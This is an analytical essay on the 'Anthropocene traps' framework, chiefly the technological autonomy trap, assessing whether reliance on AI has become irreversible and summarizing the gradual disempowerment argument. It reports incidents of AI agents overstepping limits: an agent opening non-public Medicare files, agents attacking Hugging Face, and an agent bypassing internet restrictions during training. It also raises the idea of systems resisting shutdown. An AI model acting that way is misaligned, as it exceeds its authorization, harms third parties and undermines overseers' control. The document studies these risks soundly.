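In an invented example, two groups of equal size have 20% and 80% cooperators. Each member has 1 + *p* learners, where *p* is the share of cooperators in the group, but a cooperator has 0.2 fewer because helping others takes effort. After one round, the share of cooperators falls from 20% to 17.2% in the first group and from 80% to 78.0% in the second. Their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 52.9%, because the more cooperative group grew faster.

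If the two groups merge into one, there is no longer any selection between groups, so the covariance is zero and the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 46.4%. Humanity as a whole is in the same position as the merged group. But in the model, the share of cooperators rises again if the merged group imposes a penalty larger than 0.2 on those who don't cooperate.

Few people dispute the arithmetic. Critics of group selection point out that tracking individuals and how often cooperators meet usually gives the same result, so talk of selection between groups may add nothing. Advocates reply that competition between groups causes the change, even if there are other ways to account for it.

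Applying the idea to societies raises a further problem. Societies merge, split and copy one another's institutions, so it is often unclear what counts as a group or as its offspring. It is also unclear what *w* should measure. A practice could be called fit because many people learn it, because the societies that use it survive, or because the people who follow it have more children, and these measures can disagree. One article that Jørgensen and colleagues cite, by Ramsey and De Block, has the title *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*

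Even researchers who apply evolutionary theory to sustainability do not all consider group selection the main process. Jørgensen and colleagues' introduction to the special journal issue that included the traps paper describes several explanations of how the Anthropocene arose. Waring and colleagues regard selection between cultural groups as the central process. Richerson and colleagues emphasize human agency, particularly decisions to exploit resources for short-term gain. Lenton and Scheffer emphasize the spread of systems that reinforce their own growth, such as agriculture and states.

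The case for the global traps would mostly hold even if the evolutionary theory behind them were wrong. Greenhouse gases warm the planet whatever process produced industrial society, and ordinary reasoning about free riders explains why countries find it hard to cooperate. But the claim that a single evolutionary loop generates all five traps would have to be dropped.

### How other researchers have used the framework

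Later work has mostly borrowed from the framework without testing it. *The new Geological Age that never was* (2026), a paper on whether the Anthropocene is a geological age, cites it in passing for the idea of a polycrisis. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) comes closer to a formal treatment. It represents crises as quantities that change over time and defines a polycrisis as at least two of them growing together, but describes the connection to Anthropocene traps as "still to be worked out in detail".

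*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* attributes problems such as loneliness and poor mental health to a mismatch between evolved psychology and modern conditions. Its overlap with the traps framework makes the general approach look more plausible, but it is not evidence for these particular fourteen traps. In *Navigating the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and Maniatakou (2024) ask which social capacities could help people deal with the traps. That study has the same lead researcher as the framework and takes the list of traps as its starting point, so it is not an independent check on the list.

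The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* applies all fourteen traps to AI. It finds that AI may improve efficiency and ecological research but also strengthen several traps, including growth-for-growth and infrastructure lock-in. The traps are a useful way to organize AI's possible effects, but linking AI to every trap is weak evidence for the framework, because a technology with so many uses could probably be linked to almost any list of global problems.

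## What does the framework say about autonomous technology and AI?

The framework deals with AI mainly through its ninth trap, technological autonomy, although AI could be linked to almost every trap. Jørgensen and colleagues give technological autonomy one row in their table and about half a dozen sentences in the main text, so small differences in wording matter a lot.

The framework describes the trap of autonomous technology in two ways. In the table, the problem is that "reliance on automation can backfire if systems become misaligned to human needs". In the text, it is the risk of the "actions of increasingly autonomous technology not aligning with human goals". The second description refers to the technology's actions rather than people's reliance on it, and to human goals rather than needs.

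### Reliance or behaviour, needs or goals

If the danger lies in reliance, even simple software can be part of the trap. For example, if a hospital uses one program to schedule all its operations and the program starts to schedule them badly, patients suffer because the staff no longer know how to draw up a schedule by hand. If the danger lies instead in what a system does, the system can cause harm before anyone depends on it. A trading program, for example, could lose a fortune on its first morning.

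The version about reliance fits the framework better, because an Anthropocene trap has to begin with something useful that later becomes hard to give up. In this version, the trap is also not the same as AI, although the Beijer Institute lists it among the fourteen traps simply as "artificial intelligence". The trap includes factory robots that involve little AI, and it excludes some harmful uses of AI, such as faking a politician's voice, which belong under disinformation.

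The difference between needs and goals is harder to resolve. Someone may want to keep watching videos at two in the morning but need sleep. A recommendation system that finds her another good video serves her goal but not her need, and an app that locks her phone at midnight does the opposite. The recommendation system is misaligned according to the table, and the app is misaligned according to the text.

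One of the studies that Jørgensen and colleagues cite on the harms of AI shows how this can happen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examined a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as its designers intended. But the health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

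The objective and subjective parts of well-being in the framework roughly correspond to needs and goals, so a system could be called misaligned if it damages either. This definition doesn't help when improving one part damages the other, or when people's goals conflict, as those of a landlord and a tenant often do. Needs vary less between people, so they are probably the better standard for judging a global trend. But someone then has to decide what other people need, and a system that overrode everyone's choices for their own good could count as aligned, even though many people would consider it a disaster.

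### How the trap develops

Jørgensen and colleagues regard technological autonomy as a late product of the innovation loop. Almost any material technology can leave behind expensive infrastructure or new chemicals, but autonomous systems become possible only through the ratchet effect, once people have cheap computing, sensors, large datasets and fast networks to combine.

The other half of the loop, in which people use new technology to address problems caused by existing technology, also leads towards autonomy. For example, the internet made far more material available than anyone could read, so companies wrote programs to rank it. Some of these programs promoted harmful material, so companies wrote more programs to detect it. At each step, people handed decisions to software because the previous step had produced more decisions than they could make themselves.

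AI could also speed up the loop. Globaia includes research among the activities that autonomous systems are starting to take over. If AI can do some of the inventing, the pace of invention no longer depends only on how many combinations human researchers have time to try. Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but it follows from their model.

Globaia's guide, which draws on the researchers' supplementary tables, describes the trap phase by phase:

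1. Initiation: early industrial robots and software save money and raise productivity.
2. Scaling: autonomous systems spread through globally connected activities, such as financial markets, logistics, online search and transport.
3. Masking: people document failures, such as biased decisions and false statements that AI presents as fact, but these rarely change how organizations deploy the systems.
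4. Trapping: people can no longer switch the systems off, and misalignment or misuse of a sufficiently capable system could be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

Globaia published the guide in 2026, so some of its details probably reflect later developments. For instance, its introduction to the trap mentions AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Why the researchers rated it early

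In 2023, Jørgensen and colleagues put technological autonomy in phase 2 or 3. They rated only local social capital loss as equally early. They reasoned that people were already paying attention to the risks of AI and robotics and trying to prevent some of them, though "signs of many looming system failures may currently be masked".

Attention is weak evidence that a trap is at an early phase. Climate change has received a great deal of attention for decades, yet Jørgensen and colleagues put overshoot in phase 4. It matters more whether attention leads people to change course. They considered this for disinformation, which they put in phase 3–4, and thought attempts to regulate it looked unlikely to succeed in the short term. They gave no similar forecast for AI regulation.

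The suggestion that failures may be masked is also hard to test, because no failures would be visible whether they were hidden or didn't exist. Globaia illustrates masking with the Phaeacians' ships in the *Odyssey*, which steer themselves and have never yet come to harm. In the framework's own model, however, harm has already begun by the masking phase, and people either can't see it or don't respond. A technology that works well but might fail later, like these ships, is still in the scaling phase.

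By that standard, the biased healthcare program is good evidence of masking. It did harm while it seemed to work, and checking how accurately it predicted costs could not reveal the harm. Researchers found it by comparing the program's scores with how ill the patients were. Similar audits of other systems could show how much harm is hidden, or that a system is working well.

As evidence that the trap is growing, the researchers point to rising investment in AI and robotics and to new forms of both, such as generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and self-driving cars. They cite two sources, a 2019 article on robots in construction and Stanford University's AI Index report for 2022, both published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

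Globaia adds that annual investment in AI rose from roughly $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade. That is growth of about 43% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years. However, investment mostly reflects how valuable people expect AI to become, rather than how much they rely on it. Investors could fund products that few people end up needing. Spending could also fall after companies have built their systems, just when customers find that they can't manage without them. A direct measure of reliance would be how long an organization could keep working if its automated systems stopped, and how much it would cost to return to manual work.

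### Permanence does not explain dependence

Permanence is the only trapping mechanism that Jørgensen and colleagues list for technological autonomy. It fits AI very well in one respect, because a trained model is a file that people can easily copy and store in many places. Nuclear weapons are less permanent, because building them takes practical skills that nobody has fully written down. *Tacit knowledge, weapons design, and the uninvention of nuclear weapons*, which Jørgensen and colleagues cite, considers whether such skills could die out. Copying a model takes hardly any skill, although running a large one still takes a lot of computing power and electricity.

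But people don't have to keep using a technology just because it still exists. Chemists still know how to make leaded petrol, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Dependence can also occur without permanence. For example, a bank that runs on forty-year-old software may be unable to replace it because the people who understood it have retired.

Permanence explains the trap of existential technology much better than it explains technological autonomy. Suppose 200 countries agree to give up a technology and two of them secretly keep it. The world is still in danger if the technology is a weapon that could destroy civilization, but if it is software that assigns hospital beds, the problem is nearly solved because 198 countries have stopped relying on it. Technological autonomy would work much like existential technology if an AI system were so capable that a single copy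 could do catastrophic harm, since only one group would need to keep it. Neither of the two descriptions of the autonomy trap requires such a system.

Two other mechanisms in the framework, constraints and conflict, could explain why people keep relying on AI, though Jørgensen and colleagues list neither for this trap. Constraints could apply because, as Globaia notes, a sector can't easily go back to manual work after automation has replaced its human experts. Conflict could apply because a company or country that gives up automation on its own may lose out to rivals that keep it. Adding constraints would show a difference that permanence obscures. The skills needed to work without an automated system fade when people stop practising them, while the system survives as a file even if nobody uses it.

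Globaia's description of the final phase runs these mechanisms together. It gives permanence as the reason why people will be unable to switch AI systems off, but there are several reasons why that might happen:

- Copies may have spread so widely that nobody can find them all, or a system may actively resist being shut down.
- People may be unable to do the work without the system.
- The owners may refuse to switch it off because they profit from it.

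Permanence helps explain why copies spread, but it has little to do with lost skills or owners who refuse. Yet these two problems seem more likely than the spread of copies with the kinds of system that most organizations used in 2023.

### Links to other traps

Technological autonomy is one of four traps the researchers singled out because each amplifies eight of the thirteen others. Globaia's guide names five of the eight traps that technological autonomy amplifies.

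| Trap made worse | How, according to Globaia | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Existential technology | Autonomous weapons and decentralized biotechnology widen the range of catastrophic threats | Globaia also counts some forms of advanced AI as existential technologies in their own right |
| Division | Algorithms that maximize engagement destabilize politics | The trap concerns conflict between countries, but this effect is mostly within them |
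| Dis- and misinformation | Generative AI produces false material at almost no cost | False information spread widely before generative AI |
| Local social capital loss | Social media feeds take time away from neighbours | The feeds are also the reason given for division |
| Short-termism | The guide gives no reason for this link, though it mentions elsewhere that recommendation algorithms reward immediate clicks | Election cycles and quarterly reports encourage short-termism without AI |

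AI therefore has its own trap and also appears in several others. Globaia makes these connections more explicit than the paper does. Jørgensen and colleagues use only nuclear weapons to assess existential technology, and they attribute disinformation and the loss of local social capital to digital technology in general. They are also more cautious about whether social media weakens communities, whereas Globaia claims that algorithms have "measurably destabilised politics in several countries". Jørgensen and colleagues report that polarization and social media use are correlated in many countries, which does not show that one causes the other.

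The links between traps also overlap. If advanced AI is an existential technology, then part of the link between technological autonomy and existential technology connects AI to itself. A single social media algorithm can both divide voters and keep people away from their neighbours, so one cause produces two links.

In their diagram, Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish "amplifying" from "likely amplifying" effects, but the count of eight includes both. Each rating reflects only the scorers' view of the net effect. For example, AI can help people detect false information as well as produce it.

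Having eight links is not very unusual either. Suppose the scorers had assigned their amplifying ratings at random, with a 44.5% chance for each pair. The number of links from a given trap, *X*, would then follow a binomial distribution with 13 trials, and

P(*X* ≥ 8) ≈ 0.17

If links were assigned at random, we would expect two or three of the 14 traps to reach eight links, and there would be about a one in five chance that four or more did. The count alone is therefore a weak reason to single out these four traps. The scorers did not assign ratings at random, so this doesn't show that any particular link is wrong.

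Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that addressing these traps would relieve several others. Whether it would depends on how much of the harm in the other traps comes from these ones. Suppose every trap does 100 units of harm, trap A causes 5% of the harm in each of eight other traps, and trap B causes 40% of the harm in each of two. Halving A would remove 8 × 2.5 = 20 units of harm from the other traps, while halving B would remove 2 × 20 = 40. Trap B is the better target even though it has a quarter as many links. Globaia's interactive simulation lets users weaken individual traps and see the effects, but it only illustrates leverage and doesn't measure it.

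People also need a way to weaken the trap, but Globaia lists only one established resilience capacity that directly addresses technological autonomy. The trap's rating is a better reason to act early, since a trap in phase 2 or 3 should be easier to leave than one in phase 4.

### Who controls the systems, and how capable are they?

Most of the systems in Globaia's examples have an owner, even though the word "autonomy" suggests that nobody is in charge. A bank, for example, chooses its credit-scoring program and can replace it, while a rejected applicant usually can't inspect the program and has little chance of changing it. The program may do exactly what the bank wants and still be misaligned with the applicant's needs.

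Jørgensen and colleagues recognize that powerful actors can keep global systems on a harmful course, but they don't apply this point to AI. The point affects whether better engineering can help with the trap. Better engineering may fix a program that produces results its owner doesn't want, but if the owner is satisfied and other people bear the harm, it could make the program even more effective at serving the owner.

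The number of organizations that supply the systems also matters. If thousands of employers use the same model to screen job applicants, a single fault can affect all of them at once, and an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others too. This fits the framework's simplification trap, in which systems become vulnerable because they have lost variety. The main text applies the trap to food production but not to AI.

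The paper also does not say how capable a system has to be to count. Its indicator, AI and robotics, covers both a robot arm that repeats one movement and a model that can write software. These technologies were at different phases in 2023. Lenders in many countries already relied on automated credit scoring, while self-driving taxis served only a few cities. Rating them all together as 2–3 could hide that some uses were already very hard to reverse and others had barely started.

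Setting no minimum level of capability is useful because the framework can then include harm from simple software without anyone having to decide whether a machine can have goals of its own. But a badly designed scheduling program is a very different risk from a system that could prevent people from correcting it. The hospital can recover from the first by retraining its staff. Globaia says that misalignment could become uncorrectable "at sufficient capability levels", but does not say what those levels are or how to recognize them.

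## Has reliance on AI become harder to reverse since the 2023 assessment?

Reliance on AI has probably become harder to reverse since 2023, though there is much better evidence that AI has spread than that people can no longer do without it. Jørgensen and colleagues do not appear to have updated their 2023 rating, which put technological autonomy in phase 2 or 3. The assessment below is an independent application of their model to evidence from 2025 and 2026, and they might disagree with it.

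The supplementary data for the 2023 assessment include specific criteria for each trap, based on the four general phases. Globaia keeps the range of 2–3 for AI but marks masking as the current phase. People could become unable to switch AI systems off for several unrelated reasons, so it makes sense to ask separately whether anyone can withdraw the models, whether people keep the skills to work without them, and whether organizations could still function without them.

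### How far AI has spread

Spending on AI has grown sharply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. These totals also include non-AI spending, such as on warehouses, and investment is a poor measure of reliance. But data centres, like fossil fuel infrastructure, are sunk costs, so their owners have a strong reason to keep customers using them.

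The number of industrial robots in use is still rising, but annual installations have levelled off while spending on AI has accelerated. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reported in *World Robotics 2025* that about 542,000 industrial robots were installed in 2024, close to the totals for each of the two previous years. The framework's single "growing" trend for AI and robotics does not distinguish between these patterns.

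Most American firms still don't use AI. In a US Census Bureau survey that asked the same question throughout, the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) discuss these figures. If adoption keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, reaching half will take about three and a half years. The share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher than the share of firms, since a corner shop and a large bank each count as one firm.

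Large companies have moved faster, although many have seen little benefit. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If accurate, these self-reported figures suggest that many companies could drop AI without losing much money. But how easily they could go back also depends on whether they have kept the people who used to do the work, as in the earlier example of the company that automated a task.

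Software development has changed the most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Both companies sell coding tools and reported their own figures, and they may count AI-written code differently. For example, a line that a programmer accepts after rejecting two earlier versions could reasonably count as the AI's work or the programmer's.

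The share of code is also a poor measure of what people would lose without AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Without the tools, developers would write much less code, but people who use their software might notice a far smaller difference.

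### Harms that people notice late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

The incident is a clear case of late detection but a weaker case of masking in the framework's sense, because opening a file is a breach whether or not it damages anyone's well-being. It fits the trap's description of autonomous systems' actions better than its description of reliance, because the problem did not arise from Australians depending on the agent.

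Companies can detect such incidents much faster. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. A technology company that monitors its own servers has a good chance of noticing an intruder, whereas someone whose loan application fails because of a faulty program usually has no way to know that the program was at fault.

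Delays in discovering failures matter more as AI use grows. If failures happen at a steady rate of *r* a month and people take *d* months on average to discover one, about *r* × *d* failures are undiscovered at any time. With five failures a month and an average delay of two months, about ten are undiscovered. If AI use and the failure rate both grow tenfold, that number rises to about a hundred. Masking can therefore get worse even if people discover each failure as quickly as before.

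Human checks on AI can also weaken. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how doctors perform when they use AI. Doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and in a separate trial even doctors with training in AI followed its mistaken advice. Hospitals that expect doctors to catch the AI's errors may find that the doctors tend to repeat them.

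Sánchez also describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when independent researchers tested it. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that if you pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test dates from 2021, so it supports the original suspicion that failures were going unnoticed but doesn't show that the problem has grown.

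The best recent evidence, from the MASAI trial in Sweden, is more reassuring. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. Doctors with AI support found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. The researchers then counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, where harm from missed tumours should show up. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and the researchers concluded that AI support was no worse than standard reading.

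MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or the rate of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat cancers that would never have caused trouble. Overdiagnosis would be easy to miss because every extra cancer detected looks like a success. Still, the trial tested for an important kind of hidden harm and did not find it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained files for anyone to download and run, so a released model is almost impossible to withdraw. This matters more than it did in 2023 because open models have become much more capable.

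In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi released an open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi says it scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, listed a score of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model that month. The scores are only a rough guide to usefulness or danger, but people can now permanently keep a model that is not very far behind the best.

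Developers can withdraw a closed model, unlike an open one, because they keep the file and can stop offering the service. Knowledge of how to build closed models spreads through research papers and employees who change jobs, but a rival still needs a great deal of computing power to turn that knowledge into a working model. Withdrawing a closed model can therefore make its capabilities unavailable to most people for some time, unless someone steals the file or open models catch up.

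### Do doctors lose skills when they work with AI?

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on whether skills decay. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their four Polish centres started using such software. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

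The margin of error for samples of this size is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The cause is even less certain, because the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed when the software arrived. Sánchez treats before-and-after results like these as a signal that needs further testing, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

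A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, so the last stage directly tested going back. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

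| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After returning to work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' average stayed above its starting level mostly because the mix of doctors doing the procedures changed. The three with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last stage, so they pulled the average down less than before. Among the other four, the rate hardly changed, from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but they found neither a lasting gain nor a loss once they adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

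For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93 between the last stage and the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A starting rate of 28.3% means odds of 0.283/0.717 = 0.395. At the bottom of the interval, the odds would be 0.76 × 0.395 = 0.30, a rate of about 23.1%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the interval. The Norwegian results are some evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller loss that would still matter to patients.

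The two studies also measured different things. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients when they used AI and in 26.5% when they didn't. If doctors who get used to AI stop looking carefully for very small growths, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would mostly not show that change.

The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had no reason to become dependent on it. Each doctor also did only about 180 procedures with the AI over a period of months, and ten years of daily use could have a different effect.

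Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill that others might lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that such trainees did better in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones. This is encouraging, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could easily explain the result.

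Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of procedures before they have AI, in 37% with it, and in 22% without it once they have got used to it. The gain of nine points is at the lower end of what two randomized trials found, and the loss of six is the Polish figure. If the AI is available in a share *a* of procedures, the average rate is

37*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

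which is higher than 28 whenever *a* is above 0.4. A hospital whose software works 99% of the time would be much better off with it. But giving it up would now cost the hospital 15 points instead of nine.

In this example, AI has become harder to give up but has done no net harm, so it is not a trap by the framework's definition, which requires that something has become maladaptive. It could become one if the software got worse or its price rose steeply, and it could already be one if the software never helped much. The last possibility is serious, since studies of ordinary clinical practice have found smaller benefits than the early trials did. If the true gain is close to zero, as it was for the experienced Norwegian doctors, it does little to offset any loss of skill.

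### Could organizations go back?

An organization can become dependent on AI even if all its staff keep their skills. How hard the AI is to give up depends a lot on what managers do with the time it saves. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A screening programme that kept all its radiologists and gave them other work could return to the old system fairly easily. A programme that let staff go until the remaining ones were fully occupied would need about 1.8 times its remaining capacity (1/(1 − 0.44)) to go back, and new radiologists take years to train. The trial doesn't show that any programme has done this.

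Using AI doesn't always lead people to rely on it, either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 92% on its own. The doctors with access must have passed up a lot of good advice, so they probably would have done almost as well if they had lost access to it.

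This makes adoption figures hard to interpret. A firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails and a firm that has replaced its accounts department with AI both count as users. Telling them apart would require data on what happens when the AI is unavailable, which neither the Census figures nor McKinsey's include.

Software companies are the most likely exception. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, the company would probably slow down a lot without Claude. But its engineers were writing almost all of their own code as recently as early 2025, and many presumably still could. Going back should get harder as those engineers leave and the company hires people who have never written most of their own code. It would also get harder if the code grew faster than anyone could read it, because engineers would then have to maintain programs that nobody in the company understood.

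### What the 2026 pauses show

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest evidence that a leading developer can still pause training. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

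OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down. OpenAI delayed its own work despite strong rivals and a lot of money at stake. But it acted after serious incidents, and a company that stops for a few weeks may not fall far behind. A year-long pause while rivals carried on would be a much harder test of whether conflict keeps developers on their present course.

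The pauses are even weaker evidence about whether users depend on AI, because the public had never had GPT-6.1 Astra and no hospital or bank had reorganized its work around it. Withdrawing a model that millions of people used every day would test that dependence. Stopping is easiest just before a release, because afterwards customers start to build the model into their work, and if the weights are public, the developer can't take them back.

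### An updated rating

Open-weight models are in phase 4 with respect to withdrawal. The permanence mechanism is already active, and better models make misuse more harmful. Closed models are closer to phase 2, since their developers can still withdraw them and OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold one back.

For skills, 2–3 is still the most reasonable rating. The Polish study makes it plausible that harm has begun without doctors noticing, which would be masking. But the Norwegian doctors showed no measurable decline when they went back to working without AI, which is hard to reconcile with phase 4. This rating is based almost entirely on evidence from one medical procedure, and other professions may differ. A trial that followed doctors through several years of AI use could raise or lower the rating.

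Most organizations are probably in phase 2. Adoption is still growing, many companies see little effect on their profits, and there is no good evidence that many of them have lost the ability to work without AI. Some software companies may be in phase 3, if they are losing that ability and don't realize it. Evidence for phase 4 would be organizations that tried to stop using an AI system and failed, or that kept using one they knew was doing more harm than good because they had nobody left to do the work.

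If technological autonomy needs a single rating, 2–3 still fits, although it is probably nearer to 3 than it was in 2023. Only the availability of open models has clearly reached phase 4, and availability alone doesn't make anyone rely on them.

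## How could humans gradually lose influence to AI?

People who are hard to replace usually have some say in how others treat them. A company listens to workers it can't do without, and a government has reason to be careful with people who pay its taxes and serve in its army. If AI makes people easier to replace, they could lose influence as well as skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen across the economy, culture and the state until humans permanently lose control of their civilization. They also published the argument at a machine learning conference as a position paper, *Position* (2025), which defends a view and need not report experiments.

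### The argument step by step

The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, partly because they need human labour, attention and consent.
2. AI could replace people in most of these roles, including those that require judgement.
3. Competition rewards companies, creators and governments that make the replacement, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. Institutions that need people less also respond to them less, and people lose the means to correct them.
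5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss in one speeds up losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they can't get that power back.

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit goes further and argues that civilization serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it.

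Pensioners are a partial test of that claim. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies pay them pensions and treat them when they are ill. They can vote, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. Explicit influence, such as voting, can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers and soldiers, many of whom are pensioners' children, so their situation doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody's labour.

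Another doubt is whether institutions serve people well enough today for there to be much to lose. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions are already responsive enough for people to correct them. If they aren't, the argument's later steps need another look. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree, which is enough to show that things could get worse. But people with little influence over their government now would start much closer to the end of the process.

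### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to produce those things. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI did all this work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers. Unless someone redistributed it, she would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to grow coffee for her. Strikes would also become ineffective, because a company could keep running without the strikers.

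Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI might do both. People could also start losing influence before AI can do their jobs, since there is little point in training for a job that AI will probably take. This would leave fewer skilled people and make replacing them with AI more attractive.

People may not get much warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete.

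People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a hypothetical example, people direct 70% of spending and AI systems direct 30%. Human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 10%. After 30 years, people spend 81% more than at the start, but their share has fallen from 70% to about 20%.

Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could follow if the two groups compete for something scarce. If land prices rose 6.5-fold, in line with total spending, people could afford only about 28% as much land as before, despite their higher incomes. Food and energy might become expensive for the same reason, even while entertainment was almost free.

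### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues base this part of the argument on cultural evolution. Harmful ideas and practices have often spread, but the harm has always had a limit because ideas need living people to pass them on. A movement that persuaded all its followers to starve would soon have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and choose which to repeat, an idea could keep spreading even if it was disastrous for people.

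One example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people still influence this pattern, since they made Sydney famous and companies now adjust their models to suppress it. For people to stop steering culture, AI would have to take over the audience's role as well as the author's.

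People may still give up much of their influence voluntarily. AI companions offer more patience and attention than most friends can, and AI-made entertainment is cheap and easy to tailor to one person. As more of social life involves AI, people who avoid it will miss more of what others are doing.

### The state

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives them a reason to educate people, keep them reasonably content and sometimes grant them political rights. Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.

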